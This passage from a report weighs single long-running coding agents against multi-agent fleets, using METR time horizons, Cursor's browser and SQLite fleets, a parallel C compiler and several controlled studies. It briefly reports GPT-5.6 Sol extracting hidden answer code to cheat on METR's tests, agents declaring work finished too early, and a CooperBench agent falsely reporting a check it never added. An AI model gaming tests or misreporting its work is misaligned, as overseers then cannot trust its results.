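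He still dismisses unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate freely with one another, as "mostly a distraction". He also thinks the famous fleet projects, including the browser and the C compiler, had a simple test of success, which most software lacks. In both posts the company is describing its own product, and neither post compares a managed group of Devins with one Devin on the same job. Still, ten months after telling developers to avoid multi-agent systems, the company was selling one, which suggests that a single agent was not enough for its largest tasks.

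### How long a task one agent can do

Single agents have also been improving, and METR's time horizons are the most widely cited measure of this. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, which raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached "at least 16 hours".

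These recent figures are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the lengths of the rest.

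Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how such runs were counted, and considers neither figure reliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success was a matter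 of judgment. In one task, they had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A horizon of a week would matter for the choice between one agent and many, because remembering earlier attempts should help most on tasks like METR's long ones. But METR doesn't test fleets on the same tasks, so its figures can't show that a single agent is the better choice for them.

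A buyer may also want a success rate well above 50%. Ord's constant-risk model puts the 80% horizon at about 32% of the 50% horizon, but the measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The GPT-5 figures in the table come from METR's original tasks, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 figures are the first estimates from February, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which takes it from METR's chart.

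| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk were constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h |

METR's results on individual tasks suggest that GPT-5 falls short of 80% success on tasks that take a person more than 25 minutes largely because some of them contain something it can't do, rather than because it loses its way as it works. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Cutting tasks into 25-minute pieces wouldn't remove the parts that GPT-5 can't do, since one of the workers would still have to do them.

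OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own research work. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the length would cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, a much larger drop than the one OpenAI estimated. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

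These figures also suggest that METR's tasks make single agents look more capable than they are. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The METR figure for Mythos Preview is roughly 15 to 27 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR's testers are new to each task, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR scores its tasks automatically and that very few are punishing, whereas real projects often are.

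### Keeping a goal for a long time

A task can be hard without requiring much persistence, so a time horizon is at best an indirect measure of whether an agent can stick to a goal. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, tests persistence more directly. No single decision is difficult, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones over a very long run. The collapses there didn't clearly coincide with a full context window, so a larger window or better summaries might not prevent them. In its successor, Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. A higher balance may come from better bargaining and pricing rather than better persistence, so the score alone can't show that an agent has become steadier.

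An agent will also run out of context on most long jobs. In 2025, Yan proposed using a separate model mainly to compress the record into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model to do this. Yan says the compression is hard to get right because the model has to work out which details will matter later.

Tran and Kiela's inequality also applies to compaction. A summary is made from the record, so it can't contain more information about the right next step than the record did, and each later summary can lose more. If every compaction has a 95% chance of preserving a given decision, a decision from the first few hours has about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions (0.95¹⁰). If the agent writes the decision into a file and rereads it each time, repeated summarising can't erase it. This is a good reason to keep a log like the one Mishra-Sharma had Claude maintain.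 An agent can also search its old record if the harness has kept it, but it first has to suspect that something is missing.

An agent that restarts from its own summary is therefore much like a new worker with a handoff. Its notes may be better than a planner's, because the agent that wrote them did the work and saw the code in detail, but a careful worker could leave equally good notes for its successor.

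Unlike parallel workers, the restarted agent still makes its decisions in a single sequence. If it has forgotten which style it chose for the background, it can look at the background before drawing the bird. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan says that a system with several parts should still feel to its user like "one continuous decision maker". He also accepts subagents that work in turn, each with full knowledge of what the last one did.

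By that standard, the overnight loop Osmani describes is close to being one agent, because only one round at a time changes the files. The 64 agents that translated Bun at the same time were clearly many agents, however good their shared guides were. Yan's objection about conflicting decisions applies to agents that write simultaneously. It is a much weaker reason to prefer one agent that runs for days over short-lived agents that work one after another and leave good notes.

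## Whether many agents can be coordinated: Cursor's browser and database projects

Cursor has run a large practical test of Yan's warning about agents that write at the same time. Between November 2025 and July 2026, Wilson Lin and others at the company built a series of fleets, first to write a web browser and then a database program, and published much of what went wrong. The early fleets lost most of their effort to collisions between agents, but later ones kept hundreds of agents working on one program. Cursor never gave a single long-running agent the same job under the same conditions, so the projects show that a large fleet can work, but not that it works better than a single agent.

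### Five designs for a browser fleet

The browser began as Lin's personal project, he told Willison in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). He chose a browser because it is enormous but well specified, and because anyone can see whether a page has rendered correctly.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says he started with one agent. He had Claude Opus 4.5 write a detailed plan for a browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and then repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent lost track of what it was doing, often announced success far too early, and got stuck on difficult details, though it wrote good code in small pieces. Lin then had it map how the parts of the work depended on each other, and he started separate agents on the parts by hand. They got more done, but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback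 on the project as a whole.

Changing the model helped more. GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and the harness could build a simple browser with them. Lin then switched from single agents to fleets because one agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser. His experience is evidence that Opus 4.5 lost track of a very large job, but that was not why he gave up on single agents.

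In the first proper fleet, every agent had the same role. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, which kept the others from writing until the lock was released. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them. Some tried to take a lock they already had, and others wrote to the file without one. Even when the locks worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting. Twenty agents did the work of one to three. Lin's earlier account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gives the figure as two or three.

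Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but revealed that no agent was responsible for the difficult parts. Agents avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes, and they worked for long periods without making progress on the project.

The third design therefore gave agents different roles. A planner set out the approach, an executor was solely responsible for carrying it out and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. Workers could concentrate on their own tasks because the executor oversaw the whole project. However, each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the plan stayed the same until the round ended, so an agent that started in a bad direction kept going.

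To make the fleet more flexible, Cursor combined the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously and could change the plan at any time. Cursor tried to prevent drift by having agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarising their contexts when they filled up, and including reminders of the goal in their instructions. It also dropped the judge. The combined agent now had to plan, research, start tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. It sometimes went idle for no apparent reason, stopped agents that were still working, wrote code itself, or refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. Like the lone Opus agent, it declared the project complete too soon. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs, even with workers doing most of the coding.

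The final design also divides the planning. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When part of the goal is big enough, it starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own. Each worker has a separate copy of the code and no information about the other agents. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a single handoff describing the work and any concerns, discoveries and departures from the instructions. The planner receives this as a new message even if it considered its part finished, so it can revise the plan without waiting for a round to end. The handoffs also address a problem Yan reported at Cognition, where child agents didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed.

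Cursor also gave up some quality control. An integrator agent had been checking and combining everybody's work, and hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it. Cursor had also required every commit, or saved set of changes, to be free of errors, so one typo could halt the fleet while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Cursor then let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests that a fleet also needs an agent to take regular snapshots of the code and clean them up for release.

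### The browser that came out

This last design ran for about a week without human intervention and peaked at roughly 1,000 commits an hour. Willison was told that around 2,000 agents ran at the busiest time, on several large machines with about 300 agents each, and that separate fleets worked on separate areas of the browser. The project had nearly 30,000 commits in total when he wrote about it, which would average about 180 an hour even if all of them came from that week.

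Cursor counted over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Willison later reported about 1.6 million lines of Rust, and neither source explains the difference.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. The post suggests that the browser may never have compiled, but 100 commits are too few to show this, since they represent only six minutes of work at the fleet's peak rate. Still, broken builds are a foreseeable result of tolerating errors. If hundreds of agents each make an occasional mistake and fix it quickly, there may nearly always be a mistake somewhere, and a single one can stop the whole program from compiling. Even if the error rate is low and steady, someone who downloads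 the code on an ordinary day may get a version that doesn't compile.

Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, with some misplaced or badly drawn elements. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", and that one of the company's engineers told her he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

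The agents had instructions to write the browser from scratch, but they used existing code for some of it. They used a library called Taffy to work out where some elements go on a page. One agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, rather than wait for other agents to finish the browser's own. Another agent had temporarily switched off JavaScript. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which components the agents had to write themselves.

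Other gaps in the instructions had similar effects. Agents told to implement the web's standards put a lot of work into features that few pages use. They neglected speed until Cursor asked for it and enforced time limits. The first simple version's architecture couldn't support a full browser, which Lin blames on his original specification. In a later run, he listed the libraries that agents must not use and had them reorganise the program into many separate components. The code was badly broken for a while, but the fleet had it working again within a few days. That recovery is better evidence of coordination than the commit count, though it too relies on Cursor's account.

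The developer who wrote the critical post then built a competing browser. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the developer spent three days directing one coding agent, which wrote 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. It laid out Willison's own site correctly but missed one image. The developer, posting as embedding-shape, said in *Show HN* that the agent used GPT-5.2, the same model Cursor's fleet had used.

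This is the closest to a direct comparison between a fleet and a single agent on the same kind of program. The small browser displayed Willison's site about as well as Cursor's did, with about one eightieth of the code. But a talented engineer steered the single agent, while nobody could redirect Cursor's fleet once it had started. Cursor's agents were also trying to build a JavaScript engine, whereas Willison calls the small browser a basic renderer. And Cursor was mainly using its browser to develop its harness. The comparison can't settle which approach is better, but it suggests that a million lines of code is a poor measure of what a fleet has achieved.

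### Repairs

By July 2026, Cursor had a new fleet and had it write a version of the database program SQLite, a job the old fleet had struggled with. Lin describes a series of fixes, most of them aimed at a particular way that agents interfered with one another. Git, the usual software for storing and combining code changes, relies on locks that delay large fleets, so Cursor wrote a replacement.

The old fleet sometimes built the same thing twice in different ways because two planners didn't know about each other. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves, and they must not give two agents tasks that would require each to decide the same question. This directly addresses the problem in Yan's Flappy Bird example, but it depends on the planner noticing in advance that the question will come up.

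Planners that do know about each other can still disagree, and then they change the same files back and forth. Cursor has agents write their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners record contradictory decisions, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references carry the result to the affected code.

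A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same part of a file and the software can't combine their changes automatically. In January, Lin thought workers could resolve these conflicts themselves. By July, he had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves each conflict. It handles only conflicting changes, unlike the old integrator, which slowed everyone down by handling all the work.

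Many conflicts came from a few files that agents kept adding to, with no agent responsible for their size. Workers can now flag a bloated file. The system then blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones.

Agents were also reluctant to change core code that many other parts depended on, even when it needed changing. Lin attributes this to their having learned from projects run by people. An agent may now make a focused change to core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then stops compiling, and each agent that hits an error can read the comment and update its own part. This approach needs a strict compiler like Rust's, because in a language that reveals such mismatches only when the program runs, some broken parts could go unnoticed for a long time.

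The new fleet also uses a mix of reviewing agents. Yan preferred reviewers without the writing agent's record, but Lin tried reviewers with and without it and found that neither kind caught everything.

The last fix is a folder called the Field Guide, which agents write for their successors. Every new agent starts with the folder's index in its context. Agents decide what to include, within a limit on the number of lines, and the most useful entries are surprises that would otherwise slow the next agent down. The limit matters because irrelevant text badly affected the small model in Serval's ledger experiment. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no figures for the guide on its own.

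### The old fleet against the new one

Both fleets had to implement everything in SQLite's 835-page manual in Rust, without access to the original source code, the finished program, its test suites or the internet. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents that the suite existed. The old and new fleets ran with the same models for the same amount of time. Cursor tried four combinations of planner and worker models: GPT-5.5 as both, Grok 4.5 as both, and either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 as planner with Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker.

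| Measure | Old fleet | New fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, range over the four mixes | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components of the program, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 mix | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 mix | 19,013 | 4,645 |

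The new fleet was ahead in every mix at four hours and eventually passed the whole suite in all of them. Individual four-hour scores are a little misleading, because some fleets built broad foundations first and scored badly until late in the run. The old fleet also passed the full suite in the end with Fable 5 as planner, and it reached 97% with Opus 4.8. In those two mixes, better coordination mostly helped the fleet reach a high score sooner and with far less code. With Grok 4.5, the fleet needed better coordination to keep running at all, since Cursor paused the old fleet's run before the two-hour mark.

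The old Grok run made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new run's pace, and had slightly more than one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, with at most one conflict for every two commits. Much of the drop in conflicts may therefore come from making fewer commits. That is still an improvement, because Lin thinks most of the old run's commits were busywork, and the new fleet scored higher with far fewer. Cursor says the new system peaks at around 1,000 commits a second, but the new Grok run averaged about one every seven seconds.

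Cursor introduced the repairs together, so it's unclear from the experiment which ones mattered. For instance, Lin reports no run without the reviewers. He also reports only one run of each fleet with each mix, so some of the differences could be luck.

Cursor designed and ran this test of its own system, and the reported results leave out GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed badly. Cursor had wanted to include it, but the model produced "runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced", and there was no time to adjust the instructions for it. Leaving it out was reasonable, since adjusting the instructions for one model would have spoiled the comparison, but the perfect scores therefore cover only models that already worked well with the harness. Withholding the source code was also a weaker precaution than it sounds, because SQLite's code is public and the models had very probably seen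 it in training.

The suite checks little besides the answers to queries, so a perfect score doesn't make the result a replacement for SQLite. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an outside look at the one codebase Cursor released, found about 200,000 lines of Rust and 5,650 tests. It also found no C interface, which is how other programs normally use SQLite, and no locks to let several programs share a database safely. Lin says the code looked great at first glance but that Cursor had not analysed it in depth.

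The released code comes from a different run, which used Opus 4.8 in every role, so its size can't be compared directly with the 4,645 lines of engine code in the table. But it is about 43 times as large, and Lin doesn't explain what counts as engine code. Outsiders would need the code from the other runs to check how compact that code is.

Cursor calls the Opus 4.8 run "solo", which seems to mean that many agents worked on it but all used the same model. Cursor describes the code as the swarm's output, and it also says GPT-5.5 worked "alone" in a run where that model was both planner and worker. If so, even the solo runs did not test a single long-running agent.

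### What the database cost

The text of Cursor's post gives only some of the costs. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reproduces a chart with the rest.

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
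| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 and planning cost the remaining $928, about 69% of the total, although the planner used only a small fraction of the tokens. In the GPT-5.5 run, planning cost $1,192, not much more, but the workers cost $9,373. Higher worker costs account for about 97% of the difference between the two totals.

The token counts in The Decoder's own charts suggest that Composer's lower price per token explains only part of this saving, though The Decoder attributes almost all of it to price. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus–Composer run used 2.6 billion. If workers used a similar share of the tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers used five to six times as many tokens as the Composer workers, at about four times the price per token. A buyer who switches to a cheaper worker model can't count on using fewer tokens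 as well.

The two runs with Opus 4.8 as planner make a cleaner comparison, because only the workers changed. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by 74%. But Cursor graded the all-Opus run only informally, so the two runs may not have produced equally good databases.

A more expensive planner didn't reduce the total cost. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning cost slightly less. The Composer workers it directed used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, and cost over $1,300. Fable may have planned less thoroughly and left the workers more to figure out, or the run may have gone badly. With only one run of each, it is impossible to know. Cursor makes Composer, and SpaceX, which recently bought Cursor, makes Grok, so the company benefits if customers conclude that they can use cheap models for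 most of the work.

### Six agents and a folder of locks

Coordination can also take up much of the activity in a much smaller fleet. *Building sqlite with a small swarm* (Kyars, 2026) describes a February 2026 project in which six agents, two each on Claude, Codex and Gemini, built a simplified database engine modelled on SQLite. One Claude session first wrote the design notes, an outline of the program and the testing tools. The agents then worked without a planner. Each repeatedly fetched the latest code, claimed a task by creating a lock file, did the work, compared its results with SQLite's, updated the shared notes and saved its changes.

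The agents made 154 commits over about three days, and 84 of them, or 54.5%, only claimed, released or cleaned up locks. This setup is close to Cursor's abandoned design, which had equal agents and a shared file. The agents produced about 19,000 lines of code that handled a limited range of queries. The code passed 64 queries from the suite that Cursor later used, but failed most of the queries in one file of over 1,000, usually because it didn't support that type of query.

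Kyars thinks the most helpful practices were testing often against the real SQLite and keeping firm boundaries between the parts of the program so that agents could work without touching the same code. Duplicated code was the largest problem. Kyars had set up another agent to remove it, but that agent ran only once, at the end, and stopped partway through. The shared notes also grew until the progress file alone was 490 lines long.

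The 54.5% figure overstates how much work went into coordination, since creating or deleting a lock file takes an agent far less effort than writing part of a database. Kyars had no record of how many tokens each agent used, so the true share is unknown. Cursor's figure of 20 agents doing the work of one to three better indicates how much locks can slow agents down, because it measures completed work.

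## Which kinds of work can be split

Coordination overhead depends on the job as well as the harness. In February 2026, the same month as Kyars's six-agent database, 16 agents with lock files and no planner wrote a compiler that could build the Linux kernel. They divided some of the work easily but got stuck on the rest until an engineer found a way to split it. That project and several controlled studies suggest that splitting works when the parts are fairly independent and easy to check, and that someone often has to make them that way.

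### A compiler and a kernel

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it in Rust, without internet access. Each agent picked what looked like the next obvious problem, claimed it with a lock file, worked on it in its own copy of the code and merged the result. The harness then started a new session with an empty context. After nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, the compiler had 100,000 lines of code and had cost just under $20,000.

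Sessions cost about $10 each on average. Sixteen agents running without pause for 14 days would work for 5,376 hours, so the average session lasted at most about 2.7 hours. In each session, the agent had to learn the state of the project from the notes and progress files that earlier agents had left.

For most of the project, the agents could divide the work without a planner because there were hundreds of separate failing tests, and each agent took a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

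This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel is one program, and a fault in any of its files can stop it from working. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. If one file in 1,000 was bad, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten builds. Since the agents tested different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

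Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together. A thousand files make 499,500 pairs, so finding these faults required an additional search technique.

Carlini could split the kernel work because he had a trusted compiler to compare against, which a team building something new wouldn't have. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the environment around the agents. He also split the testing, so that an agent could run a fixed random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests while other agents ran different samples. Keeping each agent's sample fixed let it notice if it broke something. With independent 10% samples, 16 agents would run about 81% of the tests between them (1 - 0.9¹⁶).

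The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processor, but it had several faults. To start Linux on the x86 processors in most PCs, a compiler has to produce 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that step. The assembler and linker Claude wrote, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, still had bugs. The compiler couldn't build every project, and its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations switched off.

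Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do. A single agent using the same model might therefore have got stuck on the same problems.

### One agent against small teams

Carlini's project has no single-agent run to compare with. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Central teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had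 a coordinator, but their agents could also message each other directly. Each team as a whole was given the same number of steps as a single agent.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the highest and lowest relative changes that Kim and colleagues report for teams. A change of +80.8% in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
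|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (central) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | -35% (independent) |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | -11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | -19.2% (central) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | -2.1% (hybrid) | -14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | -39.1% (hybrid) | -70.0% (independent) |

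The financial questions divided naturally among several agents. One could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined what they found. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Two of the three agents contributed nothing and used up part of the shared allowance. These results show how much is lost by splitting a job that one agent should do alone. A planner that recognised such a job and gave it to one agent would avoid most of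 that loss.

Kim and colleagues matched the budgets by number of steps, not tokens, and they estimate that the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. Extra computation could therefore explain some of the gain in financial analysis. The losses in Minecraft are more striking because they occurred despite the extra computation.

Anthropic's research system is an older example of the same problem. In 2025, the company reported that a lead agent with several subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on its own research test. It also reported that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single research agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so this figure doesn't show how many more tokens the team used than one agent. With a shared limit on steps, the best team that Kim and colleagues tested gained only 9.2% at web research. The tasks and models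 differed, but it seems likely that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from using more tokens.

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and concluded that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It makes sense that teams help less when there is less room for improvement, but the 45% figure is uncertain. It comes from dividing the estimated benefit of extra agents in an average case, 0.040, by the rate at which that benefit shrinks as the single agent improves, 0.236. The confidence interval for the benefit runs from -0.074 to 0.155, which moves the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to nearly 0.7 above it. The table also has exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent in office work, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised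 teams did worse in command-line work, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time.

In the study's best-known figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central check. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

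The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in success on combinations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The full model was more useful for choosing how to arrange the agents, and correctly predicted the best arrangement for a task 87% of the time. None of the teams had more than four agents, and many of the tasks took only a few steps, so these results are a weak guide to projects that last for days.

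### Pairs of programmers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether two coding agents can work on the same program. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to an open-source library. Either one agent adds both, or two agents add one each, working in separate copies of the code and messaging each other whenever they like. The harness then merges the two agents' changes, and the result must pass all the tests for both features. Khatua and colleagues checked that the features could coexist, but chose ones whose code was likely to conflict. Their own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

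Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that fall would be unavoidable if each extra agent also added a feature, because more features would have to work. If features succeeded independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 83% success per feature, which gives 57% for three features and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

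Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't measurably improve success. They were fairly good at agreeing which lines each would edit. In one case, two agents agreed on this and still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use. Yan warned about this kind of implicit decision, but here the agents could have asked each other.

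Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts by hand. In 42% of them, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as if it didn't, and in 32% an agent failed to keep a promise. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, so it couldn't verify the report.

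In the version of the study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers working under the same restrictions solved nine in ten tasks, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best agent pairs failed about half the time. So these tasks can be split, but the 2025 models were bad at working with a partner.

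The study is weaker evidence about fleets with planners, because its agents were equals working on features that its designers had chosen to overlap. A competent planner would try not to give such features to two workers at once. The central teams in Kim and colleagues' software repairs are closer to a planner with workers. They succeeded 50.6% of the time, against 52.2% for one agent. With 20 repairs and eight models, each average has a margin of error of about eight points, so the two are effectively equal. The repairs were also small enough for one agent to finish about half of them, whereas the case for fleets is strongest on jobs that are too large for one context.

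### The budget problem

Many of the studies that favour teams compare them with a single agent that had less compute. Five agents that answer a question and then debate it for another round make ten model calls, while the single agent often gets one attempt. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) revisits nine published studies, this time giving the single model several attempts as well and taking the majority answer. These attempts are independent, so any advantage the team still has should come from communication.

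A team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them (43%) the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with the majority vote instead. Only 15 of those 53 advantages had been clearly larger than chance. One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about debate. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, five agents in debate 71.5%, and a plain vote among five attempts 74.7%. The vote also needs fewer calls to the model than debate does.

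Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1%, a difference within the margin of error, and used only about 14,000 tokens per question.

He also tested what happens when no agent has all the evidence. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong candidate, and each agent had two further facts that pointed to the right one. When the model was given all the facts, it chose correctly 92.5% of the time in a single attempt of 777 tokens. Five agents with split evidence chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, after a debate that used 23,604 tokens. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the facts that only some of them had. A stronger model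 would probably share more, but Cognition's child agents had the same trouble.

The audit has one author, and six of the nine studies he chose were already sceptical of teams, so the 43% figure can't be generalised to all research. Most of the studies also used short reasoning questions, whose answers can easily be put to a majority vote, unlike software such as a web browser. A fair comparison for a large software project would give a single agent the fleet's entire budget, but none of Carlini, Sumner and Cursor ran one.

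### The numbers behind the Bun port

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes hundreds of agents working in parallel on the 11-day Bun port, whereas Sumner gives a peak of about 64. The accounts probably differ because each agent ran only briefly. The translation alone took 5,792 agent runs, four for each of the 1,448 files. Over two days, that is about 120 an hour, so hundreds of agents would have worked on the port in an afternoon even if no more than 64 ran at once.

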